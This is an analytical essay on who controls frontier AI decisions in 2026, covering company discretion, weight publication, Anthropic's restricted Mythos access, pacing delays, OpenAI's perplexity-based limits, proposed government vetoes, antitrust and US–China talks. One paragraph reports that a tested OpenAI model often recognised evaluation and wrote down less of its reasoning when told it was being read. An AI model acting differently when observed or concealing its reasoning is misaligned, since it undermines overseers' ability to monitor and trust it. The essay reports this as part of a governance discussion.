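Forethought's proposed project would share control of advanced AI among nine governments, but no such project exists. As of December 2026, each AI company decides for itself what to train, who may use it and whether to publish its weights. Its executives and board make these decisions for everyone else. Across the industry, the threshold for action is one developer, since any of them can build or release a new capability without the others' consent.

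The American companies' main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord covers AI in general.

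Under the accord, a company should monitor its models during training and use, and a separate internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should read the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems, but the accord does not require the committee's approval before a model is released. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or testing method. The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

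OpenAI's recent decisions show how much control a company's managers have over access. On 28 September it halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI released an Astra model even though safety testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. The model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers could report problems but had no vote on whether to release the model.

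### Why publishing weights is the clearest case

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, refuse requests, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the files and run them privately. A skilled user can also train the safeguards out of a copy. If the company later discovers a danger, it can stop offering the download but can't recall the copies.

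Publication therefore comes close to the unilateralist's curse in its original form. Suppose five developers can each train a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of publishing its weights. The chance that at least one publishes is 41% in the first year and 79% within three years. Once one developer has published, the other four can't reverse it.

A group could reasonably require more approvals for publishing a model than for hosting it. With five reviewers as accurate as the laboratories in the earlier examples, three approvals are enough for hosting if wrongly allowing it is only four times as bad as wrongly refusing it, but publishing should require four if wrongly allowing it is 100 times as bad.

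Refusing to publish a model's weights also makes it harder for outside researchers to study the model closely and for small companies to adapt it without depending on a few suppliers. One developer's refusal may only delay the spread of similar capabilities. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach the frontier and become broadly available. Its president, Greg Brockman, has called the period before then a "defenders window", when the best models can help people protect their systems. A refusal achieves more if defenders use that time well.

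A careful release decision protects little if someone can steal the model's weights, because theft could have the same result as publication without anyone's consent. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

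### Who may use Claude Mythos?

Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos models is the best-known attempt to give a capability to some people and withhold it from others. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. At first it gave access to about 50 organisations, mostly technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic chose the participants, although it said in its announcement of the programme, *Project Glasswing*, that it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

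The arrangement became more formal on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public, with strong restrictions in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A hospital's security team or a vaccine laboratory may therefore get help that Anthropic would refuse to a member of the public who asked the same question.

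This arrangement delegates the decision to Anthropic, which also sells the access. Anthropic could be too generous because it earns money from each customer it admits, or too strict because it would take much of the blame for a serious misuse, so it is hard to tell from outside which way it is biased. Its earlier decisions give some evidence of caution. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

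Each new customer also adds a chance of misuse. If each admitted organisation independently has a 0.5% chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 22% with 50 organisations and 92% with 500. These failures are less serious than a leak of the weights because Anthropic can cut off an account once it notices, but doing so cannot undo an attack that has already exploited a flaw. Keeping the list short also carries a risk, because attackers can target the organisations left out.

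The US government has only a small formal role in deciding access. The accord calls for companies to monitor cybersecurity and biological risks but gives no official a say over which customers a company admits. If a rival offered a comparable model to everyone, Anthropic's list would also protect very little.

### What one company's restraint achieves

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches human intentions). Mathur reports that no incident prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had also paused the general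 release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed its own delay the same day, saying it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. Six weeks may seem long when, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the estimated effect is small because Anthropic's research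 continues during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever the company learns in the meantime.

Anthropic's second measure, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Each generation of models now helps build the next, so these waits add up. If Anthropic kept this rule throughout, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, but warns that all these estimates are very uncertain.

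Outsiders can't easily confirm that any of this happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the delay was not entirely new. Tech Trenches still thinks the company probably did move something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

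Other companies didn't have to wait, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. As 80,000 Hours explains, each week that a company holds back gives rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers, so each company may want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

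### The companies' case for common limits

OpenAI also argues for common standards, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. Under such standards, a careful company wouldn't lose ground to a careless one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, treats building AI and limiting how far it may outstrip people as parts of the same aim. They argue that even a system that tries to do what people want could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

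A common standard has to make each company confident enough that all the others will hold back. Suppose a company gains 3 if every company holds back, loses 6 if it holds back and any other doesn't, and gets nothing if it races. If q is the chance that all the others hold back, the company should hold back when 3q is greater than 6(1 − q), which means q must be above two thirds. With one rival that is 90% likely to hold back, it holds back too. With four such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is about 65.6%, just below the threshold, so it races even though all five companies would prefer a slowdown.

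The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a more general model of a two-player race from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. In one case both players pause willingly, and in another both race. In a third, called Trust, both would rather pause but each fears the other won't, as in the small example. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the player behind races to catch up.

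Common standards can solve the third case if companies can check one another, but not the fourth, because the trailing player wants to race even when it knows the leader has stopped. According to The New Indian Express, the model predicts that this player will stop only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that taking away its chips won't make it stop.

### A limit that companies could measure

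A common limit needs a common measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one that developers already use in training. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is the model's average surprise at a text it has not seen before. If the text has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

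log-perplexity = −(ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln P_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures. Assuming they use natural logarithms, the last column converts them into the probability a model typically assigned to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI saw | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
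| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New capabilities expected, but nobody knows which | About 50% |

Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to go below a first score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. For example, they would need a better method than today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Later limits would work the same way. Pachocki did not set the first limit or a date for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

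The measure has serious gaps. It covers only pretraining, and the blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time through other kinds of training, so a limit based on this score alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, and OpenAI calculated its own from internal code that outsiders cannot check, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

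On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI itself proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Two rival companies publishing comparable figures within two weeks is real progress, though neither has yet agreed to stop at any particular figure.

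### Who would decide instead?

In his essay, Amodei also asked for a law requiring companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements.

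An earlier, weaker draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which an ordinary company develops AGI under the laws of its host government, and investors from around the world can buy shares in it. Either the company or the government could block a model's release. Foreign shareholders would get a share of the profits and some influence, but no veto.

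| Arrangement | Whose consent counts | What happens without a decision | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rule | The developer's executives and board | The developer may go ahead | The developer |
| Meetings under the accord | No voting rule | Each company keeps its own standards | Nobody |
| OpenAI's common limits | No voting rule, and no named judge of the safeguards | Members stay below the limit, once they have agreed on one | Left open |
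| Amodei's proposed law | The developer, unless the government blocks it | The developer may go ahead after the required tests | A government agency |
| Leaked draft bill | The developer, unless the government and a court both act | The developer may go ahead | A court |
| Open investment model | The company and its host government | The model stays closed if either refuses | The host government |
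| US–China talks | Both governments | Each stays free to act | Each government, on itself |

The meetings under the accord are the nearest thing to the industry standards body that companies have discussed since September. The signatories promised to meet regularly and agree on best practices, and Altman has suggested using the meetings to discuss perplexity. If they decide by consensus, the company with the weakest safeguards can keep the standard low. A majority could set a stricter standard, but nothing obliges the outvoted companies to follow it. OpenAI has also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. OpenAI gave no voting rule for that body either.

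The leaked bill differs from a requirement for government consent more than it may seem. Suppose five companies can each publish the weights of a model with the same dangerous capability. Each company overestimates the capability's value by 0.5 because it would profit, like the biased laboratories in the earlier example. The government and the court are unbiased, and each errs 15.9% of the time. They judge the capability once for all five companies, and everyone's errors are independent.

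| Rule for publishing | Harmful model gets out | Worthwhile model stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides | 84.2% | Almost never |
| Each company decides, unless government and court both block it | 24.6% | 2.5% |
| A company and the government must both consent | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Three of the five companies must consent | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| Four of the five companies must consent | 3.4% | 3.9% |

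Requiring a court to agree with the government makes it harder to block a good model. It also nearly doubles the chance that a harmful one is released, compared with a rule that requires the government's consent. The real difference would probably be larger, because it is harder to prove that harm is "imminent" and "catastrophic" than to prove that a model does more harm than good. A government might have strong evidence of danger and still lose because it couldn't say when the harm would come.

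In the last row, a vote among companies looks better than either government check, even though all five companies are biased. But companies that train and test similar models in similar ways will often miss the same danger, and an outvoted company might not obey. The vote would also work badly if companies used it to hold back a competitor.

State laws could add further vetoes. If several large states could each forbid a release, a company that wanted to serve the whole country would in effect need consent from all of them, so the states would be deciding by unanimity. The leaked bill would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it. In his November essay, which thezvi quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

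### Could the companies become a cartel?

American competition law already treats some agreements to slow down as illegal. Under the Sherman Act, courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but if an agreement's only purpose is to restrict output, they condemn it without weighing either. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint promise to slow AI development this way, and that a good safety reason would then be unlikely to save it. The law firm thinks a court would view companies more favorably if they jointly funded safety research and set their own timetables.

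The legally safest agreement is therefore one that leaves every company free to race. Existing exemptions for joint research protect companies only partly. Amodei recognised the problem in the first pacing essay, in September, and suggested government mediation or a waiver of the antitrust rules. Altman and Elon Musk supported that essay on the day it appeared, but they could not have met and voted on a limit without antitrust risk.

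There is good reason for legal scrutiny. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would stifle new companies while large ones could afford to comply. It also questions whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they inspect, noting that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who thinks the leading companies would write the rules and then shut out newcomers.

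The cartel objection is stronger against some rules than others. A cartel of leading companies would be unlikely to want a cap on capability, which restrains the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. But expensive audits burden small companies more, and a ban on publishing weights would remove the free models that compete with the leaders' paid ones. A group that adopted such rules should not let its members be the only judges of them. It could give votes to people with no stake in the companies and apply the most expensive requirements only to models near the frontier.

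Outside evaluators would help expose abuses and broken promises. Amodei's September proposal would place them inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, like the supervisors American regulators station in large banks. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, but thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators would only report what they found, so someone else would need the power to act on it.

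### Could a government misuse a veto?

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official could block a model to punish a company that had criticised the government, to help a favoured competitor, or to extract an unrelated concession. This is the hold-out problem that Buchanan and Tullock described, except that the one holding out is a regulator rather than a fellow member of the group.

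A clear procedure would limit such abuse, but Lifland doubts it could eliminate disputed judgements, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. Lifland still wants the government to have the power, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. A court could review a refusal afterwards, but the model would stay closed while the judges considered whether the officials had acted fairly. Under the leaked bill, the model could stay in use while the government tried to prove its case.

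A government might also use its veto too rarely. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed slowing down, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". An administration that thinks this way may approve a model that its own testers consider dangerous. The two consents in Bostrom's open investment model could both fail as safeguards, because the company's desire for profit and the host government's desire for the lead both favor approval. The second veto protects best when the company and the government have different reasons to say yes.

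Legislation can also be too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree that takes a whole day to say hello. If a legislature takes years to set a limit, companies may already have surpassed the models it was written for. This is a reason to prefer a law that names an agency and a procedure over one that fixes a numerical limit.

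### What about everyone outside the agreement?

Neither an American law nor a vote among American companies would bind a developer in China. Amodei's September essay proposed talks in four stages, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause. The first reactions were hostile. The New Indian Express reported that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and Alberto reported that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

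After a summit that September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said AI should remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

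No voting rule exists for these talks, but a joint limit would need both governments' consent, and deadlock leaves both free to continue.

Checking compliance would be difficult even if they agreed. Amodei compared the third stage, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, with the Soviet–American treaties that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, partly because countries couldn't reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Negotiators on AI might similarly have to start with things they can observe, such as chips and large data centres, or agree to let inspectors inside.

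People who want to slow AI development disagree about whether Chinese consent is necessary. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably essential. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, but that American companies are far enough ahead to take more care. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from the answers of American models, from published ideas and proven techniques, and sometimes from stolen secrets.

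Because of that dependence, some kinds of delay would shrink the American lead less than they seem to. If American companies kept each finished model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would shrink the lead more, though perhaps less than people expect. If each step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by only about a third of a step.

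These estimates concern the race between two countries, and ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it. They don't address the risk that a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights a year later. An agreement among the leaders would delay that release, but a single outsider could still decide to publish.
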